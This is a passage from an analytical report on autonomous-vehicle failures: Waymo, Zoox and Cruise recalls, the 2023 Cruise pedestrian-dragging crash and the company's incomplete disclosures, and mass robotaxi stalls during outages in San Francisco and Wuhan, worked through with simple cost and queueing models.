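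A gate is much larger than a chain, and a car would rarely miss one altogether. But gates open, and NHTSA called such barriers "semi-stationary". Software could correctly recognise a closed gate and then wrongly predict that it would open in time. Waymo didn't say how many of the 16 collisions involved chains or gates, or which were failures of detection. The collisions may well have had several causes. Waymo had already listed them as an area for improvement when the investigation began, and it claimed only that its final update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of more.

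### Prediction: a towed pickup, a long bus and a driveway

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup's front wheels, which were trailing, were turned to one side and kept the pickup at an angle. The tow truck drove straight, while the pickup behind it was partly in the lane to the right.

A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo described both as low-speed contacts without injuries and said the software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle".

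Waymo didn't say what motion the software had predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck, as towed vehicles normally do, or that it would move in the direction of its own length, as nearly all vehicles do. For example, a pickup angled 10 degrees from the lane and driving along its own length at 25 mph would move sideways at 25 × sin(10°), or about 4.3 mph. That is a little over 6 feet per second, enough to leave a 12-foot lane in about two seconds. Software that assumed the pickup was moving this way could plan to drive through a space that the pickup would actually still occupy.

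The software didn't correct itself, even though it makes a new prediction many times a second and every observation of the pickup would have contradicted the previous prediction. If each new prediction starts from the same mistaken assumption, the software can keep predicting that the lane will clear in two seconds until the car hits the pickup. Waymo described the pickup as "persistently angled" across the two lanes, so the evidence was available for as long as the car could detect it. Comparing recent predictions with what then happened would have justified slowing down. It is unknown whether Waymo's update added such a comparison or just added backwards pickups to the training data. NHTSA wrote back to ask for the name and description of the component at fault. The public copy of the report gives both, but the cause field still reads "NR".

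Cruise, then the robotaxi company of General Motors, gave a much clearer account of its collision with an articulated bus, which had two rigid sections joined by a flexible one. On March 23, 2023, the bus pulled out from a stop in San Francisco in front of a Cruise car. The car's software detected both sections. As the bus straightened out, its rear section hid the front section from the car. Then the bus slowed down.

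The software sensibly kept track of the bus's front section while it was hidden. But it treated that section as still moving forward in traffic, and so predicted that the rear would follow, even though the rear was in plain view and slowing. Cruise said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that the car therefore braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

Predicting the back of a bus from the front usually works well, because the front moves first. Here the software gave more weight to its guess about the hidden front than to its measurement of the visible rear. Cruise entered "NR" for the cause and didn't explain this weighting, but it did say that the faulty part of the software had arrived with the release of January 12, 2023. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, yet the fault led to only one collision in ten weeks. For the collision to happen, the bus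 had to pull out so that both sections showed, line up so that one hid the other, and then brake within a few seconds. Cruise didn't describe what it had changed in January, so it is unclear whether a test with an ordinary bus journey would have exposed the problem.

Zoox's Las Vegas crash of April 8, 2025 came from wrongly predicting what another driver would do. A passenger car edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi, then stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox concluded that its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would keep moving. In a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International, Zoox said the robotaxi slowed and steered right, while the other car stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Steering right would apparently have taken the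 robotaxi behind the car if it had kept moving, but instead took the robotaxi towards it.

The word "confident" is important here. Drivers edging out of driveways sometimes go and sometimes stop, and no software can know which every time. It can only give each future a sensible probability. Let steering behind the other car cost 1 if that car keeps going and 1,000 if it stops, and let braking in the lane cost 20 either way. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens:

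| Predicted chance that the other car stops | Cost of steering behind it | Cost of braking in the lane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 11 | 20 | steer |
| 10% | about 101 | 20 | brake |

In both rows, the software predicts that the other car will probably keep going, but only the first row's outcome depends on that prediction being right. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events it rates as 10% likely happen. The fault Zoox described is poor calibration, which can cause harm even when the future rated most likely is usually the right one.

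Zoox found through simulation that the problem would arise only above 40 mph. Braking distance explains part of this. A car that brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity needs about 43 feet to stop from 30 mph and about 97 feet from 45 mph, so at lower speeds the software has more room to detect its mistake. But Zoox's wording suggests that the overconfident prediction itself occurred only at higher speeds, and the company gave no reason for that, since the cause field only restates the problem.

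The two accounts also differ on how fast the other car approached. In its public statement, Zoox described the passenger car as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. In the recall report it described a vehicle that encroaches "incrementally", and NHTSA (2025) summarised the fault as involving a vehicle that approaches slowly. The difference matters because a car that rushes towards the road and stops at the last moment would surprise many human drivers, whereas cars creep forward and stop every day. The recall report is probably the better guide, since Zoox wrote it after the investigation and submitted it to a regulator, but neither account includes a measured speed.

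### Choice of action: floodwater in San Antonio

In the flood case, the software detected the hazard, but the car still drove into it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, and Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports extreme weather at the time. Waymo told NHTSA that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

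Waymo itself described the water as untraversable. The company didn't tell NHTSA how deep the water was, how fast the car entered it or what happened to the car afterwards, and it left the cause blank. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on "higher speed roadways", but didn't explain why the road's speed mattered. A likely reason is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, because another driver may hit the stationary car from behind. A planner that accounts for this risk will require stronger evidence of deep water before it stops on a fast road than on a slow one.

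Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 500 to driving into water that is too deep, 1 to driving into shallow water, 30 to stopping on a fast road, and 5 to stopping on a quiet street. If the software estimates a 4% chance that the water is too deep, the expected penalty for driving on is 0.04 × 500 + 0.96 × 1, or about 21, so the car stops on the quiet street but drives on along the fast road. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty for driving on is about 51, and the car stops on both. Waymo hasn't said that its planner works this way, but this kind of trade-off would produce the pattern in the recall.

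Choice of action is hard to separate from recognition in this example, because engineers could change the outcome either by raising the penalty for deep water or by giving the software a better estimate of the depth. "Potentially untraversable" suggests that the software's assessment was uncertain. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface of floodwater, not the road beneath it. In principle, the software could use the stored map to estimate depth. If the water's edge meets the road at one height and the map shows that the road dips two feet below that, the water is about two feet deep, unless the flood has washed the road away.

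But a car doesn't have to be certain of the water's depth to stop short and request remote assistance when it detects water it may not be able to cross. Waymo mentions no such request in its account. Slowing down was a good response during the approach because it left more time to examine the water. It made much less sense as the final response, since the car could drive through shallow water anyway and would be in trouble in deep water at any speed. This failure therefore belongs under choice of action, even though a better depth estimate might also have prevented it.

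### Memory: an officer hidden from view

On May 8, 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. According to AutoSpies, cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

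If that account is right, the software had already done the difficult part. It had picked out a person, recognised a hand signal, and obeyed it. It failed when the officer went out of view, and it seems to have stopped applying the instruction.

An ADS commonly keeps hidden objects on record for a while, as Cruise's software did with the front of the bus. An instruction needs different handling because it has no position or speed to project forward, and it stays in force until someone cancels it. To follow it properly, the software has to store "this officer told us to wait" separately from the observation of the officer, and it needs a rule for when to delete the instruction.

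That rule is not obvious. If the car waits for an explicit signal to go, it may sit at the intersection long after the officer has left, but if it drops the stop signal too soon, it drives into traffic. Suppose that officers change the direction of traffic at random times, on average every 30 seconds. After the car has lost sight of an officer for 3 seconds, the chance that the signal still stands is e^(−3/30), or about 90%. After 30 seconds it is about 37%. Since driving out wrongly is far more dangerous than waiting a little longer, the car should hardly ever go just because it has briefly lost sight of the officer. It is not known how long the officer was out of view in this crash or how Waymo's update handles the problem.

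Waymo also filed a crash report in May 2026, as NHTSA requires for certain crashes involving ADS. It describes a crash in Austin at an intersection where police were directing traffic. This is probably the same event, though the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) omits the exact day. The Waymo car stopped, waited for cross-traffic to clear and moved into the intersection. A passenger car then entered on an officer's direction. The Waymo car slowed to yield, and the front left of the passenger car hit the Waymo car's front right side. The listed speed is 8 mph. Both cars needed towing, and nobody reported an injury.

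This earlier version doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop, or that the car lost sight of anyone. Waymo may not have known yet, as companies have to file these reports within days. The difference matters because a car that stops and then moves when cross-traffic clears might have been obeying an officer, but it might also have been yielding to the traffic and ignoring the officer, which would be a failure of recognition. Waymo later said the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of him or her, The Straits Times reported. That favours the memory explanation, though only the company's logs could settle the question.

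In the crash report, Waymo also marked the crash as having happened within the car's operating scope. The car was therefore supposed to handle a police officer directing traffic, however rarely that came up.

Zoox had a similar problem with a person. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but didn't touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox said its cars might set off "without continuing to detect" a person lying next to them. The fault affected cars that were stopped or moving at less than half a metre per second, roughly 1 mph.

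Here a sensor limit and a memory fault probably both contributed. A person lying against the side of a car may be in a blind spot, or may be too close and too low for the software to recognise. But the software had been tracking the rider moments earlier, and people who fall beside a car don't usually leave within seconds. Even if the rider was completely hidden from the sensors, the software could have kept the rider on record and waited. Zoox again restates the defect in the cause field, so it is unclear whether the company fixed the detection, the memory or both.

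Waymo's school-bus errors, in which cars stopped and then drove on too early, look similar. But they may have a different cause, because Waymo told NHTSA in the same passage about features designed to keep its cars from delaying buses.

### What better sensors would cure

When a car drives into smoke or water, it is natural to ask for better sensors. The companies' descriptions of the eight failures give some idea of how much such sensors would help in each case.

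| Failure | Earliest step that failed | Would better sensors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke | Recognition | Probably, if the software could tell smoke from steam |
| Waymo, utility pole | Recognition | Probably not, since the pole already had a score |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Recognition, and perhaps response | Probably with some chains, less with gates |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Prediction | Very little |
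| Cruise, articulated bus | Prediction | No, since the slowing rear section was in view |
| Zoox, car in a driveway | Prediction | Very little |
| Waymo, floodwater | Choice of action | Perhaps, by measuring depth |
| Waymo, hand signal | Memory | Only if they could see past the traffic |

These judgements rest on incomplete descriptions, and the entry for gates and chains could easily change if Waymo published the details of each collision. Even so, better sensors look like a promising fix for only two or three of the eight cases.

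Better measurements can also make prediction easier. A sharp enough camera could show that the rear wheels of the towed pickup were turned, or that the nose of the car in the driveway was dipping as its driver braked. Earlier detection also gives the software more time to recover from a bad prediction. But the software has to use the extra information correctly. Cruise's software could already measure that the back of the bus was slowing, and it still predicted that the bus would keep moving.

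More sensitive detection can also cause problems. A new lidar that picks up every chain will also pick up more drifting leaves and steam. The software then depends even more on something like Waymo's damage score to decide what to ignore, and an error in that score led a Waymo car to hit the utility pole.

The other repairs have drawbacks too. Zoox could lower its software's confidence about cars in driveways, but then the robotaxi would brake for more drivers who were never going to stop. Waymo could raise the penalty for entering water, but then more cars would stop at puddles on fast roads. If cars remembered hand signals for longer, some would keep waiting after the officer had left.

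## Pulling over when that makes things worse: the Cruise crash of October 2023

What an ADS does after a collision can hurt somebody more than the collision did. On October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped with her underneath. Then it pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet.

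Most of the public evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) to California's Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise told officials and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Both firms worked for Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines and recommended assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

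### Two impacts in three seconds

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan waiting in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled.

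| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
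| 1.78 | The Cruise car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Cruise software had been tracking the woman for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her, and had classified her correctly. The Cruise car had more than doubled its speed while she was still in its lane, because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane by the time the car got there. But Koopman points out that California drivers must take care around a pedestrian in a crosswalk, normally by slowing down, and he thinks the car may have broken that rule.

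About two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other, or that one of them might then end up in front of the Cruise car.

After the first impact, the woman tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, and the software began to lose track of her. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. After that it detected only an unknown object in the road ahead. It treated the object as a possible person and ordered hard braking, but the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her.

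### Could the Cruise car have stopped?

Cruise said in its summary of the findings that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent more cautiously wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

Even the cautious version is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. When the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car was 2.9 seconds, or about 75 feet, from the point where it would hit her. A car braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity stops from 18 mph in about 16 feet. If the software had taken a full second to react, the car would have travelled about 42 feet and stopped more than 30 feet short of that point. A simple rule like "brake when a car hits a person nearby" would apparently have kept the Cruise car from hitting her.

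Once she had landed in the lane, the car had far less room to stop. She was 21.5 feet ahead, and braking from 18.4 mph takes about 16 feet, which leaves roughly 5 feet, or 0.2 seconds, for the software and the brakes to respond. Koopman, citing a later page of Exponent's analysis, says braking at that moment would still have avoided hitting her. No human could have reacted that fast. Exponent says most drivers need up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night.

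Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, which may well be true. But companies often cite fast reactions as a reason to trust driverless cars, and this car had the time to use them. Exponent did accept that the software contributed to the crash by failing to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. In this crash, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. The software rated a side impact as less severe and responded with what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic.

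To work out where the impact had occurred, the software used the woman's last tracked position. By then she was so close to the car that its body blocked the lidar's view of all but one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

That error alone might not have made the car move, since the car was already in the outermost lane and so met the location requirement for stopping. But Cruise's map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the spot. The car set off to find a better one a twentieth of a second after stopping.

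The software had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect its decision to pull over. After a collision, it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a person. It pulled over because it had the wrong position for her.

The car dragged her for about seven seconds. Her feet and lower legs were visible to its left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. One of the front wheels spun as her body resisted the car's movement. The left rear wheel then began turning at a different speed from the others, which triggered a check designed to detect malfunctions that impair the car's ability to drive. The software stopped the car, still with no record of a person under it. Without that check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

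Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman concludes that companies must look for functional insufficiencies, as ISO 21448 defines them, as well as defects. The wrong label in the map is an exception because it is an ordinary mistake.

### A safe fallback and a wrong input

A fallback aims to bring the car to a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

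Pulling over is usually sensible all the same. A car with a failing camera is a danger to others if it stops in a traffic lane, and moving it to the kerb harms nobody. Some invented numbers show how the same policy can go badly wrong. Let staying in the lane cost 1, for the blocked traffic and the chance of another crash. Let pulling over cost nothing if nobody is under the car and 1,000 if somebody is. If p is the chance that somebody is there, pulling over is the better choice only when

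1,000 × p < 1

which means a chance below 0.1%. Over all the occasions on which a robotaxi pulls over, p is probably far lower than that, and the policy looks excellent. But suppose the car has just reported a side impact with a possible pedestrian, and that one such report in 100 really means a person under the car. The expected cost of pulling over is now 10, and the car should stay where it is. So a collision detector that is right 99% of the time is not good enough for this decision.

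The detector is also most likely to be wrong when an error would do the most harm, because a person at or under the front bumper is hard for the sensors to detect and would be injured if the car moved. The average error rate over ordinary collisions won't show this, because so few of them leave a person in that position.

Koopman puts more weight on having the car wait than on improving its detector. He argues that after such a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including any who may be underneath, and that it should normally wait for remote assistance. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging entirely. The wait need not have been long, because remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it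 was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one of them saw the woman "flung onto hood".

Waiting has drawbacks. A stopped car blocks traffic, and Koopman suspects that public anger over stalled robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly. Remote staff can also misjudge what they see. Cruise first logged this crash as a minor collision, apparently based on their description. But blocking traffic for a few seconds does far less harm than moving a car with a person under it.

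### What Cruise told officials

A Cruise engineering director posted at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly".

Cruise nevertheless didn't raise the matter in its briefings. Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole event and to answer any questions, on the theory that the video would speak for itself. The results, as Quinn Emanuel reconstructed them, varied a good deal:

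- At the NHTSA meeting, a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, but the company sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.
- At the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), most of the Cruise staff remembered playing the full video, with glitches. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.
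- San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video without interruption. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes.

NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, filed the same afternoon, left out that the car had pulled over and dragged the pedestrian. In its ten-day report, Cruise said it had nothing to update. A paralegal wrote both reports with little supervision, though a senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve the first. Cruise added these details only in its third report, in November, after General Motors had urged it to.

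The company told reporters even less. Its communications staff kept saying that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, well into the afternoon of October 3, when senior members of that team already knew this was untrue. They wanted to correct news stories that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and they feared that any new detail would start another round of coverage.

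Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone had tried to mislead them. It argued that a company with something to hide would probably not have sent the full video to NHTSA on the first day. That is a fair point about the video, but it is less convincing for the written reports. The law firm interviewed no regulators, and it heard that at least one employee who attended the DMV meeting had been relieved that the officials missed the dragging.

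Luu, an engineer who republished the report, wrote that the behaviour it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. He may be right about the industry. But an office software company can usually let customers discover a fault for themselves, whereas Cruise's fault endangered pedestrians who had no dealings with the company.

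### Suspension, recall and closure

The DMV obtained the full video on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. Within days, Cruise paused driverless operation in every other city, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust.

On November 2, Cruise filed a recall of the software on all 950 of its cars. Cruise wrote in the recall document, which NHTSA published, that the software could make a car pull over when it should stay put, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise said that its software update would have kept the car still on October 2, and promised to install it before driverless service resumed.

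Cruise's engineers had already asked on October 3 whether the company should stop the fleet until it had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an edge case. The full chain of events was probably very rare, but the recall describes a much broader hazard, since there are many ways a pedestrian can end up on the ground in front of a car.

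Vogt resigned in November. Ten other employees involved in the briefings also left, and in December Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019 and that General Motors had begun "slashing spending" on it.

The fines were small by comparison. According to Fortune (2024), California's Public Utilities Commission could have fined Cruise about $1.5 million for the omissions, and Cruise offered $75,000. It eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. Two months later, it settled a federal criminal case by paying $500,000 and admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. That admission fits poorly with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. Cruise still had not resumed driverless service when General Motors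 stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The driving error and the disclosure

The woman's injuries and the recall both resulted from the driving, but the suspension is harder to attribute. The DMV gave two reasons in its order: the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had failed to disclose a movement that might have worsened the woman's injuries. The DMV learned of the dragging and the omission at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

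NHTSA had the full video within a day and didn't demand an immediate halt. On October 16, it opened an investigation that also covered other incidents with pedestrians, and the recall followed. This suggests that a regulator with all the facts might have accepted a repair and a temporary pause. The comparison with the DMV is rough, since the DMV issues permits and NHTSA doesn't, and NHTSA officials also complained that Cruise hadn't told them about the dragging.

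Koopman thinks the communication failure was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, although its review did not cover vehicle safety, so it was unlikely to blame the software. They are probably right that the communication failure made the outcome so severe. The dragging alone would very likely have led to a recall, and perhaps a short suspension, but Cruise need not have lost most of its senior leadership.

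Cruise's candour mattered because the DMV relied on the company for the video and the vehicle data. At the time of the crash, the two were also discussing a larger fleet in San Francisco. Once the department had found one serious omission, it had little reason to trust the rest of what Cruise told it. The omission also delayed a safety decision. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads with the same fault for another three weeks, and for part of that time the DMV didn't know the fault existed.

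The disclosure explains less about why General Motors ended the business 14 months later. The company cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, and Cruise had huge losses before the crash. The fines came to about $2.1 million, less than 0.04% of what Cruise had already lost. A long halt to driverless service surely made those losses harder to justify, but General Motors might have closed Cruise anyway.

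## Many cars stopping at once, and cars in the way of emergency crews

The Cruise car should have stayed where it first stopped. When a single car on an ordinary street meets a situation it can't handle, stopping is nearly always the right fallback. A stationary car can't run anybody over, other drivers can usually get round it, and a remote assistant can soon suggest how to proceed.

The same stop can cause harm when several hundred cars make it at once, because other drivers may have no way around them and the remote staff have several hundred requests to answer. A single car can also cause harm by stopping in front of an ambulance.

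### Why blocked streets multiply

Picture a district of 1,000 blocks, each with two lanes in the same direction. One stopped car leaves the other lane open, so a block closes only when both lanes have a stopped car in them. If N cars stop at random places, each lane of each block has roughly an N/2,000 chance of holding one, and the expected number of closed blocks is about

1,000 × (N/2,000)² = N²/4,000

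With 10 stopped cars this comes to 0.025, so most likely no block closes. With 100 it comes to 2.5, so ten times as many stopped cars close a hundred times as many blocks on average.

Stopped cars block real streets more easily, because many streets have only one lane each way and cars that stop for the same reason tend to stop in the same places. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, six Waymo cars blocked one intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation of city records.

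An ADS deciding whether to stop may well not account for other cars stopping at the same time. If its penalty for blocking a lane is based on the assumption that traffic can use the next one, the penalty will be far too low when fifty other cars in the fleet make the same choice. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail from one shared cause, such as the same software fault or, in San Francisco, the same power outage.

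### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everybody stops and then takes turns.

This mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check early in its deployment, out of caution. The check makes sense at a single intersection, because the cameras might have missed a lit red signal, and running a red light is far worse than waiting ten seconds.

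Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well, and its records are in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already out |
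| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars to its depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
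| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of Waymo cars causing trouble |

Waymo didn't explain why the serious trouble began five hours after the first signals failed. Evening traffic was building by then, and more signals may have failed. The sun also sets shortly before five in San Francisco in late December, and the darkness may have made unlit signals harder to recognise.

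Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

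Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. It points out that its count includes waits in ordinary traffic, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved had parked out of the way. The city's own count is probably too low, because city workers had more urgent work than writing reports. SFMTA identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

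The most useful missing figure is how long the stops lasted, because the total of 1,593 counts a two-minute wait the same as an hour-long one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to give the durations.

Emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers had also called five times without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message, so Waymo had six months' warning that the hotline could fail in a busy period. In December, Mayor Daniel Lurie again contacted the company himself and asked it to get the cars off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

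### How the queue for remote assistance grows

Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, 50 staff are on duty, and each request takes two minutes. The time until the last car gets its answer is

(1,000 requests / 50 staff) × 2 minutes = 40 minutes

The average car waits 21 minutes for an answer, but the first 50 wait only two minutes, so a test with 50 cars would not reveal the long delays.

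Requests usually arrive over time, so the rate matters most. Fifty staff who each need two minutes per request can answer 25 a minute. At 20 requests a minute, hardly any queue forms, but at 30 the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 12 minutes. A fairly small rise in requests can therefore cause steadily growing delays in a system that had been working well, which fits the five quiet hours in San Francisco. Stopped cars also disrupt the traffic around them, which can cause other cars to ask for help.

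Waymo (2026) said in February that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 70 had been free and each of the 829 cars in the outage area had asked one question at once, with each taking two minutes to answer, the last answer would have come after about 24 minutes. But the staff also covered other cities, and a car that got through one dark intersection might need to ask again at the next. Nobody outside the companies can say how much spare capacity they normally have. Seven companies answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

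Hiring more staff shortens the wait only gradually. In the example, doubling the staff to 100 still leaves the last car waiting 20 minutes, and most of the new staff would have little to do on a normal day. Reducing the requests from 1,000 to 100 cuts the last car's wait to four minutes with the original 50 staff.

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so the software has an explanation for the dark signals and the cars send fewer requests. The company also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals so that it can step in earlier. The drawback is that the cars cross more dark intersections without a human check. That may be reasonable after 7,000 crossings in one day, but Waymo hasn't published the data outsiders would need to judge.

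The order of the queue matters too. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cars are blocking emergency vehicles. If staff answer those first, all 20 get help within two minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a way to prioritise urgent problems. But staff have to know which cars are urgent, and Waymo said the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline dispatchers were using to try to report them.

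A marker for blackouts doesn't help with other causes of mass stopping. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On November 18, several stopped at flooded intersections in the city, and Waymo paused the service there at about 11 a.m. (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping at floodwater is better than driving into it, as the car in San Antonio did, but a car still needs a place to stop outside the intersection.

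### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan on a Tuesday evening. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., and the authorities sent traffic officers and Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

The widely reported figure of 100 cars comes from one traffic officer, who said in a video from the news outlet The Paper that at least that many were affected (Reuters, 2026). The figure is plausible but rough. Police attributed the stall to a "system failure" and said the cars couldn't move. The investigation was still open the next day, and no official finding on the cause seems to have become public since.

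"System failure" could mean a faulty software release, a broken data link or a crash on Baidu's servers, each of which needs a different repair. If the software stopped the cars because they had lost contact with a server, the fallback may have worked as Baidu designed it. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) claims that the cars activated no emergency protocol, but an emergency protocol can consist of stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on.

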